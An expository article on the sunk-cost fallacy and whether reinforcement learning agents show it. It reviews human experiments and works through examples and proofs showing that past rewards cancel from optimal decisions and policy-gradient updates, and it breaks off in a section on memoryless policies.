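# Sunk-cost bias in reinforcement learning agents

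## The sunk-cost fallacy and reinforcement learning

A sunk cost is one that someone has already paid and cannot recover. The sunk-cost fallacy is the mistake of continuing with something because of such a cost. In the standard example, a man buys a cinema ticket, realises after half an hour that the film is dreadful and that he would rather be at home, but stays to the end because he paid for the ticket. The money is gone whether he stays or leaves, so the ticket price has no bearing on how he should spend the next ninety minutes. Psychologists and economists have studied the fallacy in people since the early 1980s. Machine learning researchers have recently asked whether it also occurs in reinforcement learning agents, which are computer programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

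### What counts as a sunk-cost effect

People sit through bad films for many reasons, so staying in the cinema is weak evidence of the sunk-cost fallacy. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) gives a clearer example, adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. A man wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy a ticket and come along. As they get ready to leave, a blizzard starts. The winner decides that the snow would be more unpleasant than the game would be enjoyable, and wants to stay in. The friend wants to go to avoid wasting the $12 ticket. If they like football and mind the cold equally, their disagreement can only be due to the $12.

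This is the sunk-cost effect: past spending changes the choice to continue or quit although the future is the same. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, put it in symbols. Take two options, X and Y, and let r be the amount of money, time or effort that a person has already sunk into X. Write C({X, Y}; r) for the option the person picks. The person shows the effect if, for some r greater than zero,

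C({X, Y}; r) = X, but C({X, Y}; 0) = Y.

For the friend, X is going to the game, Y is staying in and r is $12. The definition requires that r not itself change how good X or Y is. A builder who has half finished a bridge is often right to finish it, because completing half a bridge costs less than building a whole one. The earlier spending made continuing a better option, so the builder's choice to continue is not evidence of a sunk-cost effect.

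A sunk-cost effect can be harmless. Someone who goes to the gym more often because the membership was expensive shows the effect, and may be glad of it. Christopher Olivola, a marketing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Time magazine in 2018 that the effect becomes a fallacy when it pushes people into things that make them unhappy or worse off. Ronayne and colleagues instead reserve "fallacy" for cases where the person also believes that the option with resources sunk into it is the better one. Olivola's definition suits machines better, because it is usually easier to measure how well a program did than to establish what it believes. Under his definition, a sunk-cost fallacy is a sunk-cost effect that leaves the decision-maker worse off by its own goals. The man in the cinema commits it if he would have preferred the evening at home. "Sunk-cost bias" is another name for the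 fallacy, and the usual one in mathematical work such as *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021).

Over-persistence means continuing when quitting would be better, whatever the cause. The sunk-cost fallacy is one of several possible causes. A woman who stays in the cinema because she wrongly expects the second half of the film to be better is over-persisting, but not because of sunk cost, since she would have stayed just as long on a free ticket. An observer who sees only that someone failed to quit cannot tell which cause was responsible.

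Escalation of commitment, a term from the study of organisations, means putting more into a course of action that is already failing. Britain and France kept paying for the Concorde airliner after it was clear that the project would not make money. Biologists and economists named the "Concorde effect" after this case, attributing the decision entirely to the money already spent. That money may have been part of the reason, but the governments also had legal and political reasons not to pull out, and a minister who wants to avoid blame can have a selfish reason to keep a doomed project alive.

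### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards, without showing it the right answers. A small invented task is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

A robot stands over a buried box. A gauge shows how many spadefuls of earth cover the box. At each step the robot can dig or leave. Every dig loses the robot 1 point, and the dig that reaches the box also earns 10 points. Leaving earns 2 points and ends the task.

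The *agent* is the system that acts, here the program that controls the robot. The *state* is the situation it acts in, here the reading on the gauge. Digging and leaving are its *actions*. Leaving is an *exit action*, which lets the agent abandon its current course for a known alternative. The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step, and a cost is a negative reward. An *episode* is one run of the task, from the start until the task ends or time runs out. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, for instance "dig if the gauge reads 7 or less, otherwise leave". A policy can also assign probabilities to actions, such as digging nine times out of ten at a given reading.

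In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, the next reward and the next state depend only on the present state and the action taken. The digging task fits this definition because when the gauge reads 9, one dig loses the robot 1 point and brings the reading to 8, no matter how the robot got there.

What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of its rewards. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, defines the return at step t as

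G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

and so on to the end of the episode, where r_t is the reward at step t. The number γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*. It lies between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose the gauge reads 3 and the robot digs until it reaches the box. Its rewards are −1, −1 and then 9, which is the 10 points for the box minus the cost of the last dig. With γ = 1, meaning no discounting, the return is 7. With γ = 0.9 it is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9, or 5.39.

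Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, and it favours reaching the goal quickly. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as a guess at the chance that everything stops at the next step. If γ is too low, the agent becomes short-sighted. A digging robot with γ = 0 compares the −1 for the next dig with the 2 for leaving, and leaves every box that is more than one dig away. So an agent can quit too early as well as too late, and the discount factor affects which mistake it makes.

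The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action first and then follows its policy. The numbers below are calculated without discounting, for a robot that keeps digging once it has started.

| Spadefuls left | Q-value of digging | Q-value of leaving | Better action |
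|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −2 | 2 | leave |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | leave |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | either |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | dig |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | dig |

The robot has to estimate the numbers in this table from experience, and many learning methods do so one step at a time. Say the robot digs at a reading of 9, loses 1 point and arrives at 8, where its current estimate of the value is 2. It then moves its estimate for digging at 9 towards −1 + 2 = 1. Over many episodes, these corrections spread the effect of the box's value from the estimate for the last spadeful back to the estimate for the first. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network supplies the estimates, or the policy itself, because realistic tasks have far too many states to list in a table. A network can generalise from the states it was trained on to new ones, but its outputs for the new states may be wrong.

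### Sunk cost in the digging task

Two robots are each at a reading of 9. One began there. The other began at 12 and has dug three times, perhaps because it was still trying actions at random. From here on, each robot gets 1 point if it digs to the box and 2 if it leaves, so leaving is better for both.

If a robot leaves when it has just arrived at 9 but keeps digging when it took three digs to get there, it shows the sunk-cost effect. It also loses a point by digging, so this is the fallacy as well. If it digs in both cases, it is over-persisting for some other reason. Perhaps training has left it with an estimate of 4 for digging at 9, when the true value is 1. If the designer never gave it the option to leave, it will also dig in both cases, but we can't learn from this how it weighs past digs.

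An agent can also appear to commit the sunk-cost fallacy when it is making the right decision. Suppose the robot starts at 12 and digs five times, so that the gauge reads 7. It should never have started, but from 7 it should carry on, since digging to the box brings 3 more points and leaving brings only 2. Over the whole episode, it will finish on −2 if it continues and −3 if it quits. A bystander who knows only that the robot has put five digs into a bad project and won't stop would see this as the fallacy. But the robot has good reason to continue because seven spadefuls remain, and the five it has already moved matter only because they reduced the number left to dig.

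A *memoryless policy* uses only the current observation and keeps no record of earlier steps. In *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) study such policies for tasks in which the agent does not observe the full state. If the digging robot observes only the gauge reading, a fixed memoryless policy must give both robots at 9 the same probability of leaving.

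Many tasks require memory, though. Suppose the gauge breaks, and the robot knows that every box lies 12 spadefuls down. It then has to count its digs to work out how many remain. Its choices will rightly depend on its past effort, which is now its only evidence about the future. When an agent sees only part of the state, the best policy can depend on the whole history of observations and actions. That history gives the agent what it needs to reason well about the future, but it also includes a record of what the agent has spent.

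Language-model agents are an important case of this. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and reading their results. Before each step, it usually reads a record of what it has done so far, including failed attempts.

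### How the question arose

In *The Courage to Stop* (2025), Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues asked whether deep reinforcement learning agents trained to maximise cumulative reward suffer from the sunk-cost fallacy. They introduced the fallacy with the example of the film and the ticket, but they use the term for an agent's tendency to continue an episode until it terminates. This is closer to over-persistence than to a sunk-cost effect, because it involves no comparison between agents that have spent different amounts.

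The definition of the return seems to rule out the sunk-cost fallacy. The return at step t begins with the reward at step t, so points the robot lost earlier are not in the sum and cannot make digging look better or leaving look worse. The man in the cinema can feel that leaving would waste his money, but the formula for the return has no term for waste. If an agent really does choose whatever maximises its expected return from now on, it seems to ignore past losses, as economists recommend and people often fail to do.

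Reinforcement learning agents may still show sunk-cost bias because of how they are trained. Designers train an agent to maximise reward, but the trained agent may fall well short of that. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the field's standard textbook, which says that an agent can always be trying to get more reward without ever reaching the maximum. Training shapes the agent's policy through a limited number of episodes, so its estimates may be badly off in situations it rarely met. If long effort usually led to reward during training, a policy with memory might learn to treat long effort as a reason to continue, and keep doing so in a task where effort no longer predicts reward. A language model may also have picked up the habit from the large amount of human writing it was trained on, since people do count sunk costs.

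## Experiments and field studies on people and investors

People who have paid more for something usually use it more, but this is poor evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Someone who pays full price for a theatre season ticket probably likes the theatre more than someone who waits for a discount, and might go more often even if the tickets were free. To rule this out, an experimenter has to vary the price while keeping the product and the kind of buyer the same.

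### Things people have already paid for

Arkes and Blumer tested the sunk-cost effect on people buying season tickets for the Ohio University Theater's 1982–83 season. After each of the first 60 buyers asked for a ticket, the seller charged them a randomly assigned price of $15, $13 or $8. The full price was $15, and the seller explained the lower prices as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who were buying as couples, since couples decide together whether to go. They counted the colour-coded ticket stubs after each play.

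| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used per buyer, first five plays | Tickets used per buyer, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, the people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets each than the others. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly.

This is the best-known field experiment on sunk costs, but its evidence is fairly weak. Price had no significant effect over the whole season. The first-half differences are significant at the usual 5 per cent level only on a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility of a difference in the other direction. A $2 discount reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount, which is odd if people were trying to get their money's worth. A promotion may also have made the plays seem less worth seeing.

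Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro ran a larger trial of the same kind in Zambia, published in 2010, using a disinfectant for drinking water. They too varied the price at random after people had agreed to buy. According to the economist Corina Haita's working paper *Sunk-Cost Fallacy with Partial Reversibility* (2014), the trial found no significant effect of the price paid on use. However, the same households did show a sunk-cost effect in their answers to hypothetical questions.

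Most of Arkes and Blumer's evidence comes from hypothetical questions. In one, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ski trip to Wisconsin, that both fell on the same weekend, and that they could return neither. Although they were told they would enjoy Wisconsin more, 33 of 61 chose Michigan. In a second version, other students imagined choosing between the same two trips after winning a radio prize, and 44 of 86 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer wrote this version to test whether it matters whose money is at stake, but it also serves as a control because the prize-winners had spent nothing. They chose Michigan about as often, which suggests that many students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip. This also weakens Arkes and Blumer's finding that economics teaching does not help, because they tested it with the ski question. About a third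 of students chose Michigan whether or not they had studied economics.

In one study, 89 students answered a question about a person who had bought two identical TV dinners, one on sale for $3 and the other for $5, and had heated both but could eat only one. Of the students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and 2 would eat the $3 dinner. Preferring the $5 dinner is a sunk-cost effect in the strict sense, because nothing about the future favours it. The effect is harmless here, since the meal is the same either way.

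### Unfinished projects

An agent in the middle of a long task is more like a manager deciding whether to put more money into an unfinished project than a theatre-goer deciding how often to attend. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 per cent complete, a rival starts selling one that is faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10 per cent of the research money to finish. Other students read that an employee had just suggested using the last $1 million of the research funds to build such a plane, and only 10 of 60 agreed.

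Past spending may not be the reason for this very large difference. The first airline has a nearly finished plane and the second has only an idea, so the stories differ in progress as well as in money spent. Conlon and Garland varied progress and spending separately in a 1993 study and found that people's willingness to continue depended on how complete the project was, not on how much it had cost.

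Research on escalation of commitment began with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which the organisational psychologist Barry Staw had business students play an executive at an imaginary company with falling profits. Some students first chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, should get an extra $10 million for research and development, while others read that somebody else had made this choice. All the students then read about the next five years, in which the chosen division had either recovered or sunk further into loss while the other did the opposite. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

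*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports Staw's figures for students who made the first choice of division themselves. They gave their division 64.8 per cent of the new money (about $13 million) if it had done badly and 46.0 per cent (about $9 million) if it had done well. Staw also found that students gave a failing division much more if they had chosen it themselves than if someone else had.

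This experiment does not measure a sunk-cost effect as such, though people often cite it as evidence of the sunk-cost fallacy. Every student started from the same $10 million of past spending. Staw varied who was responsible for that spending and how it had turned out, because he wanted to know whether people commit more money to justify their own decisions. He also could not show that anyone decided badly. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the students had too little information to work out which division would earn more, and could reasonably have funded either.

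Staw's result has also proved hard to repeat. Armstrong and colleagues adapted the task to advertising and product design, and made seven comparisons with 365 students, all of whom made the first choice themselves. Students put more into a failing choice than into a successful one in only two of the seven. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) gave Staw's materials to Polish speakers and analysed 365 participants, about 1.5 times as many as Staw had. Participants gave more money to whichever product was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. However, Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw asked the responsible students to explain their first choice in writing, and having to defend a decision may be part of what makes people stick to it. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation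 of Commitment* (2025), partly supported Staw's result. Researchers have since given the same task to language models, so the reliability of the human result matters for machines too.

### Investment experiments

Machine learning papers cite two more recent studies as evidence of the fallacy in investment decisions. One is Haita-Falah (2017), *Sunk-cost fallacy and cognitive ability in individual decision-making*, a laboratory experiment that compares people who have sunk a high cost, a low cost or nothing. Haita's working paper, which seems to be an earlier report on the same research, describes such a design in detail.

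Students in Rome played for small sums of real money. Some received 40 units of asset A free. Others bought the 40 units for 100 or 200 experimental euros each, knowing that they could sell them back for 300 each at the end. Haita gave the buyers enough extra cash that everyone held 40 units of A and 900 in cash. The students learned only afterwards that they had to finish with exactly 50 units, in any mixture of A and a second asset, B. Each unit of either asset would pay 300 at the end. B cost 30 a unit, and they could sell A for between 50 and 90 a unit, so everyone's best plan was to sell all 40 units of A and buy 50 of B.

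Students who had paid nothing for A ended up with 22.4 units of B on average, compared with 15.7 for those who had paid 100 a unit and 19.5 for those who had paid 200. Only the difference between the free group and the 100 group was significant. Haita-Falah's published article also reports a weak effect, but one that is significant only for the high cost. If these are two analyses of one experiment, the result depends heavily on the method of analysis.

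Many of the students also seem to have misunderstood the task. Even in the free group, only 27 per cent found the best plan, and some students wrote afterwards that they had chosen at random. They had little reason to try harder, since a student who kept all 40 units of A when it was selling at 70 gave up 1,600 experimental euros, worth about €1.07. Haita-Falah found strong evidence of the fallacy among people with high cognitive ability. They may be more prone to it, or they may just have understood the task, whereas someone who can't see that B is the better buy will keep A regardless of what it cost.

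Other experiments with real money disagree about the direction of the effect. Tait and colleagues, in *Loss Aversion as a Potential Factor in the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, cite earlier work in which people were more likely to commit the fallacy after a larger first investment. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the reverse when they paid people according to their decisions. Participants who had put more into a project at the first stage were less likely to continue at the second, although hypothetical questions in the same study produced the usual bias. Ronayne and colleagues did find an effect with real stakes. Their participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a plainly better one, but 23 per cent kept the worse ticket. Ronayne and colleagues attributed about a third of this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue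 what they already own.

*The feeling of throwing good money after bad* (Dijkstra and Hong, 2019) is the other study that machine learning papers cite. Its participants, who were not investors, read about hypothetical everyday situations, such as a dull film in a hotel room or a hobby project that had become boring. In one of its four studies, 57 people answered on a scale from 1 (carry on to the end) to 5 (stop at once). Their average was 3.04 when the scenario said they had paid $10.95 for the film or spent five years on the project, and 3.90 when the film was free or the project was a month old. People also felt worse in the high-investment versions, and those whose feelings worsened most showed the largest sunk-cost effect.

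Dijkstra and Hong conclude that bad feelings keep people investing, and that people can protect themselves by keeping their minds free of other demands. Their last study fits the second claim badly. Participants had to remember either a difficult or an easy pattern of check marks while they decided. Those with the difficult pattern were more willing to quit, both in the high-investment versions (4.01 against 3.47) and in the low-investment versions (4.55 against 4.13). Higher past investment lowered willingness to quit by 0.54 points with the difficult pattern and 0.66 with the easy one, so the mental load made little difference to the effect of past investment.

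Reinforcement learning agents usually spend time steps rather than money, and the evidence for sunk-cost bias in people is weaker for time and effort than for money. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out to replicate a 2001 study by Dilip Soman, which found a smaller sunk-cost effect for time than for money. Dijkstra and Hong's participants were likewise more willing to abandon effort than money. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), however, found an effect of mental effort when people chose whether to keep working on virtual projects that might fail.

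### Basketball players and losing shares

Professionals with a lot at stake may also count sunk costs. In *Sunk Costs in the NBA* (1995), Staw and Hoang studied the draft, in which American basketball teams take turns picking new players. Early picks are scarce and valuable, and a team cannot get one back after using it. After controlling for on-court performance, injuries and position, Staw and Hoang found that teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early and kept them longer.

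But teams draft a player early because they think he is good, and they may know things about him that the statistics miss. A coach may also play a famous young player because the crowd wants to see him or because he needs practice. Camerer and Weber tested several such explanations in 1999 and still found a sunk-cost effect, but a smaller one.

The evidence on investors mainly concerns their reluctance to sell shares at a loss. In *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (1998), Terrance Odean examined 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker. On days when investors sold something, they sold 14.8 per cent of the shares that were above their purchase price and 9.8 per cent of those below it. The winners they sold did better over the next year than the losers they kept, so the habit cost them money.

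The purchase price is a sunk cost, so keeping a bad share because of it would be a clear case of the fallacy. But shares that have risen and shares that have fallen can have different prospects. An investor who believes, rightly or wrongly, that fallen shares tend to bounce back will also keep the losers, and any mistake would then be in the forecast. Investors may also keep losers because selling at a loss is painful in itself. Haita uses this explanation, known as realisation utility, for the two-asset experiment.

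### Why people count sunk costs

Thaler explained the friend who goes out in the blizzard with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, in which each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. As a made-up example, suppose that losing x dollars hurts by √x, that sitting in the snow is as bad as losing $12, and that the game brings 3.5 of pleasure. For somebody with a free ticket, the snow hurts by √12, or about 3.5, which cancels the pleasure of the game, so he doesn't mind whether he goes. The friend has already lost $12, so if he goes, the money and the snow together hurt by √24, or about 4.9, which leaves him at 3.5 − 4.9 = −1.4. Staying at home leaves him at −3.5, so he goes.

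The friend in the example goes out into the snow because the curve flattens. This explanation is usually called loss aversion, although that term means that losses hurt more than equal gains please. Negrini and colleagues argue that loss aversion can explain why their participants did the opposite and gave up sooner after a large investment. A standard reinforcement learning agent has no flattening curve. It adds up its rewards, so losing a point counts the same after twenty lost points as after none. It could behave like the friend if its designer scored it on a curved function of its running total.

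Arkes and Blumer thought people honour sunk costs mainly to avoid looking wasteful. They asked students to imagine owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt rival's press for $10,000. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press. When it had just spent the money on a new press of its own, 43 of 81 said they would, although the rival's press offered the same percentage improvement in both cases. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of later work by Arkes, reproduced two of three studies, and in one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason. A reinforcement learning agent has no such aversion unless its reward penalises waste.

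Staw's explanation, self-justification, depends on having someone to justify yourself to. A program learning to play a video game has no reputation or self-image to protect. But if people grade a program's work and mark it down for dropping a plan, it could learn to stick to bad plans for much the same reason an ambitious manager does.

Past spending can also make people too hopeful. Students who read about the half-built radar-proof plane put its chance of financial success at 41 per cent on average, against 34 per cent for those who read that it had only been proposed. Arkes and Hutzel, in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect* (2000), told some participants the exact chance of success, and they still showed the effect, so it doesn't require inflated hopes. Inflated hopes may still be the closest parallel to reinforcement learning, because an agent can easily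 overestimate the value of continuing. The overestimate would be a sunk-cost effect only if it grew with what the agent had spent.

The digging robot has more reason to continue when it is close to finishing, because it has less left to dig. Anyone who ran the airline experiment on it could therefore mistake a correct decision to continue for sunk-cost bias.

### Whether honouring sunk costs is irrational

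In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), the economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue that it is often rational to let past spending affect a decision. One reason is that the past provides information. If buses run every half hour and a woman has waited twenty minutes, she should probably keep waiting. Money and time are also limited, so a company that has spent most of its budget on one project may not be able to afford another. They add that people are more willing to work with a firm known for finishing what it starts.

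Baliga and Ely also argue in *Mnemonomics* (2011) that it can be sensible for someone with a poor memory to count a project's past cost somewhat in its favor. An investor who returns to a project after some years may have forgotten why it looked promising but still remember what it cost. If she would have paid $6 million only for something she expected to be worth more, the $6 million is evidence that she once had good reasons to invest.

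These are good reasons to continue, but they all concern the future, so someone who believes that honoring sunk costs is a fallacy can accept them all. A man who has just reached the bus stop and reads on a screen that the last bus left twenty minutes ago should expect the next bus as soon as the woman does, although he hasn't waited. If he would leave and she would stay, and they are otherwise alike, then her twenty minutes of waiting are influencing her in a way that the timetable does not justify. Similarly, a new manager who inherits the forgetful investor's files can treat the $6 million as evidence without having spent any of it.

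The arguments help explain why people might have the habit. Finishing what one has started is often right, and working out each time whether it is right takes effort. A person who follows this rule everywhere will sometimes follow it where it makes no sense, as the 21 students did with the $5 dinner. The students lost nothing by it, but an investor who applies the same rule to a falling share can lose a good deal of money.

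## Theory: what past spending means to an agent that maximises reward

An investor may hold on to a falling share because of what they paid for it. For a reinforcement learning agent, the equivalent of the purchase price is the reward it has already gained or lost in the episode. Under certain conditions, this amount provably cannot affect which action maximises the agent's expected return. Where those conditions fail, an agent can have good reason to take its past rewards into account.

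### Why past rewards cancel

Suppose an agent has reached step t of an episode. Let P stand for the discounted sum of the rewards it has received so far:

P = r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(t−1) r_{t−1}

The return from the start of the episode is then

G_0 = P + γ^t G_t,

where G_t is the return from step t onward. The agent must now choose between continuing and quitting. Continuing gives the higher expected total if

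P + γ^t E[G_t | continue] > P + γ^t E[G_t | quit].

Nothing the agent does now can change P, so P is the same on both sides and we can subtract it. We can also divide by γ^t, which is positive, leaving a comparison between two expected future returns. An agent that has lost 6 points should therefore make the same choice as one that has lost 6,000 if they face the same future.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, describe standard reinforcement learning in the same way. They add a starting amount to the agent's return and show that, when the goal is to maximise the expected total, this amount is a constant that can be taken outside the maximisation.

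So far, this removes only past rewards, not the information past events may give about the future. In a Markov decision process, past events give no information about the future beyond what the present state gives. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, an appendix to its online course on deep reinforcement learning, uses this fact to show that the expected future return given the entire past equals the expected future return given only the latest state and action, which is the Q-value.

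The argument needs two conditions, and *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) states both. The agent must observe the full state, and the value of an episode must be a sum of separate contributions from each step. The agent can then choose the best action using only the current state and time. Time matters if there is a deadline, since an agent with two steps left should not begin a three-step job.

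The mathematician Richard Bellman put the idea in general terms in 1954, in a passage that *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) quotes. Under his "principle of optimality", whatever an agent's first state and first decisions were, its remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it has reached. An agent that should never have started a project still has to make the best of where it is. The principle leads to the Bellman equation, which gives the Q-value of action a in state s for an agent that acts optimally afterwards:

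Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Everything on the right-hand side lies in the future. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, adjusts its estimates to fit this equation, so its updates never include losses from earlier in the episode. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the statistician David Blackwell proved that if an agent has finitely many actions, some optimal policy uses only the current state.

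### A half-finished project

An agent loses 2 points at each step of a project and gains 10 points on completing the last step. Quitting adds or subtracts no points. The agent starts work without knowing how long the project will take. After three steps it has lost 6 points, and it learns that four steps remain. It will lose 8 more points and gain 10 if it finishes, so continuing is worth +2. Its total loss on the project will then be 4 points, compared with 6 if it quits now.

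A second agent that takes over an identical project at this stage, having spent nothing, is also 2 points better off if it finishes.

If six steps remain, finishing takes 12 points and earns 10, so continuing is worth −2 and both agents should quit. A person in the first agent's position might want to go on so that the 6 points aren't wasted, but that would increase the loss from 6 to 8.

The table gives the value of finishing the project for different numbers of remaining steps and different discount factors. With one step left, the value is always 8, the payoff minus the cost of the step. The Bellman equation gives each later row by multiplying the row above by γ and subtracting 2.

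| Steps left | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.20 | 4.40 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.68 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.41 | −0.78 |
| 5 | 0 | −1.63 | −2.63 |
| 6 | −2 | −3.47 | −4.10 |

Discounting lowers the value of finishing a project like this because the costs begin at once and the payoff comes last. With four steps left and γ = 0.9, the discounted costs are 2, 1.80, 1.62 and 1.46, and the discounted payoff is 7.29, which leaves 0.41. With γ = 0.8, the payoff shrinks to 5.12 and no longer covers the costs. The agent should finish if γ is above about 0.87 and quit if it is below. Two agents with different discount factors can therefore spend the same amount on the same project, make opposite choices, and both maximise their own discounted reward. A researcher who wants to show that an agent persists too long or gives up too early has to say which discount factor they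 are assuming.

*Optimal Project Management* (2026) analyses a continuous version of this problem, in which effort carries a penalty throughout and the reward comes only on completion. The best policy is to abandon the project at a certain low level of progress and, above that level, to increase effort as progress increases. A less patient owner asks for more effort if the project is close enough to completion and for less if it is not. Effort rises with progress because the reward is getting closer, but an observer might call this escalation of commitment, since more and more effort goes into a project that has already absorbed a lot of it. If the same project had reached the same stage without any effort, the best level of effort from then on would be the same.

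### What an agent learns from whole episodes

Some methods learn which actions are best from the results of whole episodes. An agent that loses 6 points, continues and then gains 2 finishes on −4. If training scores the decision to continue by this total, the agent might seem to learn to let the lost 6 points affect its choice.

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. Let θ be the parameters of the policy's neural network, and π_θ(a | s) the probability it gives to action a in state s. Moving θ in the direction of the gradient of log π_θ(a | s) makes the action more likely. In its simplest form, the REINFORCE algorithm runs an episode and moves θ in this direction for every action the agent took, in proportion to the return of the whole episode. If the return is negative, it moves θ the opposite way and makes the actions less likely.

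Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, gives a short proof that rewards from before an action contribute nothing to its average update. For any earlier step k < t,

E[∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · r_k] = 0.

To see why, hold fixed everything that happened before the agent chose its action at step t. The earlier reward r_k is now a constant, so it moves outside the average. What remains is the average gradient over the actions that the agent might take:

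Σ π_θ(a | s) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) = Σ ∇π_θ(a | s) = ∇ Σ π_θ(a | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The last step holds because the action probabilities add up to 1 for every θ, so changing θ can raise some only by lowering others by the same total amount.

Suppose the agent has lost 6 points on the project and continues with probability 0.8. For simplicity, assume that it either finishes the project or quits at once, and that a single parameter, the log-odds of continuing, controls the choice. The gradient is then +0.2 if the agent continues and −0.8 if it quits. Multiplying by the past loss of −6 gives −1.2 and +4.8, so the past loss makes continuing less likely after the agent continues and more likely after it quits. The agent continues four times as often as it quits, so the average effect of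 the past loss is 0.8 × (−1.2) + 0.2 × 4.8 = 0.

The future rewards do not cancel, because continuing earns 2 points and quitting earns 0. They produce an average update of 0.8 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.32 in favour of continuing. Using the totals for the whole episode, −4 for continuing and −6 for quitting, gives the same average, but the individual updates vary much more. A single update is either −0.8 or +4.8 with totals, and either 0.4 or 0 with future rewards alone, a range one fourteenth as wide.

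Practitioners therefore often replace the full return with the *reward-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from step t onward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes this as often the first practical improvement on the simplest form of REINFORCE. Practitioners can improve the method further by subtracting a *baseline*, such as an estimate of the state's value, so that a good result from an easy position earns less credit than the same result from a difficult one. By the same identity, a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the action the agent is about to take.

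Later rewards stay in the average because they carry information about the action. OpenAI gives the example of someone who chooses each morning, with equal probability, between jogging and going to work early. If we know the person got to work early today, we know they did not jog, but knowing only what happened before the choice leaves the odds of a jog even.

This also holds for a policy with memory. If the policy's input includes a record of everything the agent has spent, we can hold that record fixed along with everything else, and the contribution of past rewards still averages to zero.

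Language models often learn in settings with no past rewards to remove. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a setting, in which the reward arrives at the very end and the same final outcome scales the update for every step. In a small sample of runs, a pointless step in a successful run therefore earns as much credit as a useful one. This setting can also produce over-persistence for a simpler reason. If success earns 1 point, failure and quitting earn nothing, and extra steps carry no penalty, an agent with no discounting can never gain by quitting. It should continue as long as there is any chance of success, however much its owner is paying for computing time.

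The proof concerns the average update, so it does not guarantee that a particular trained agent is free of errors. Discounting can also distort what an agent learns. *Classical Policy Gradient* points out that maximising the discounted return from the start of an episode does not preserve Bellman's principle. The factor γ^t cancels when we compare two actions at the same step, but the same network chooses the actions at every step, and it may have to do worse in some states to do better in others. With γ = 0.9, a decision at step 30 carries about 4 per cent of the weight of a decision at step 0. An agent could therefore learn to make good early decisions and poor late ones. If the poor decisions happened to be failures to quit, the agent would appear less likely to quit the more it had spent.

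### Policies that cannot see what they have spent

In a Markov decision process, the best policy does not need to take past spending into account. A memoryless policy can use this information only if the current observation, o, reveals it. Its probability of quitting is π(quit | o), so two agents with the same policy and the same o are equally likely to quit, like the two digging robots at a reading of 9. If o does not reveal past spending, a fixed memoryless policy cannot show a sunk-cost effect, however badly trained it is. It can still persist too long, but it will do so equally after high and low spending.

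The argument fails if the observation includes past spending in some form. Many video games show the score on the screen, and a trading program can usually see its bank balance. If every step costs the same, a step counter reveals exactly how much the agent has spent.

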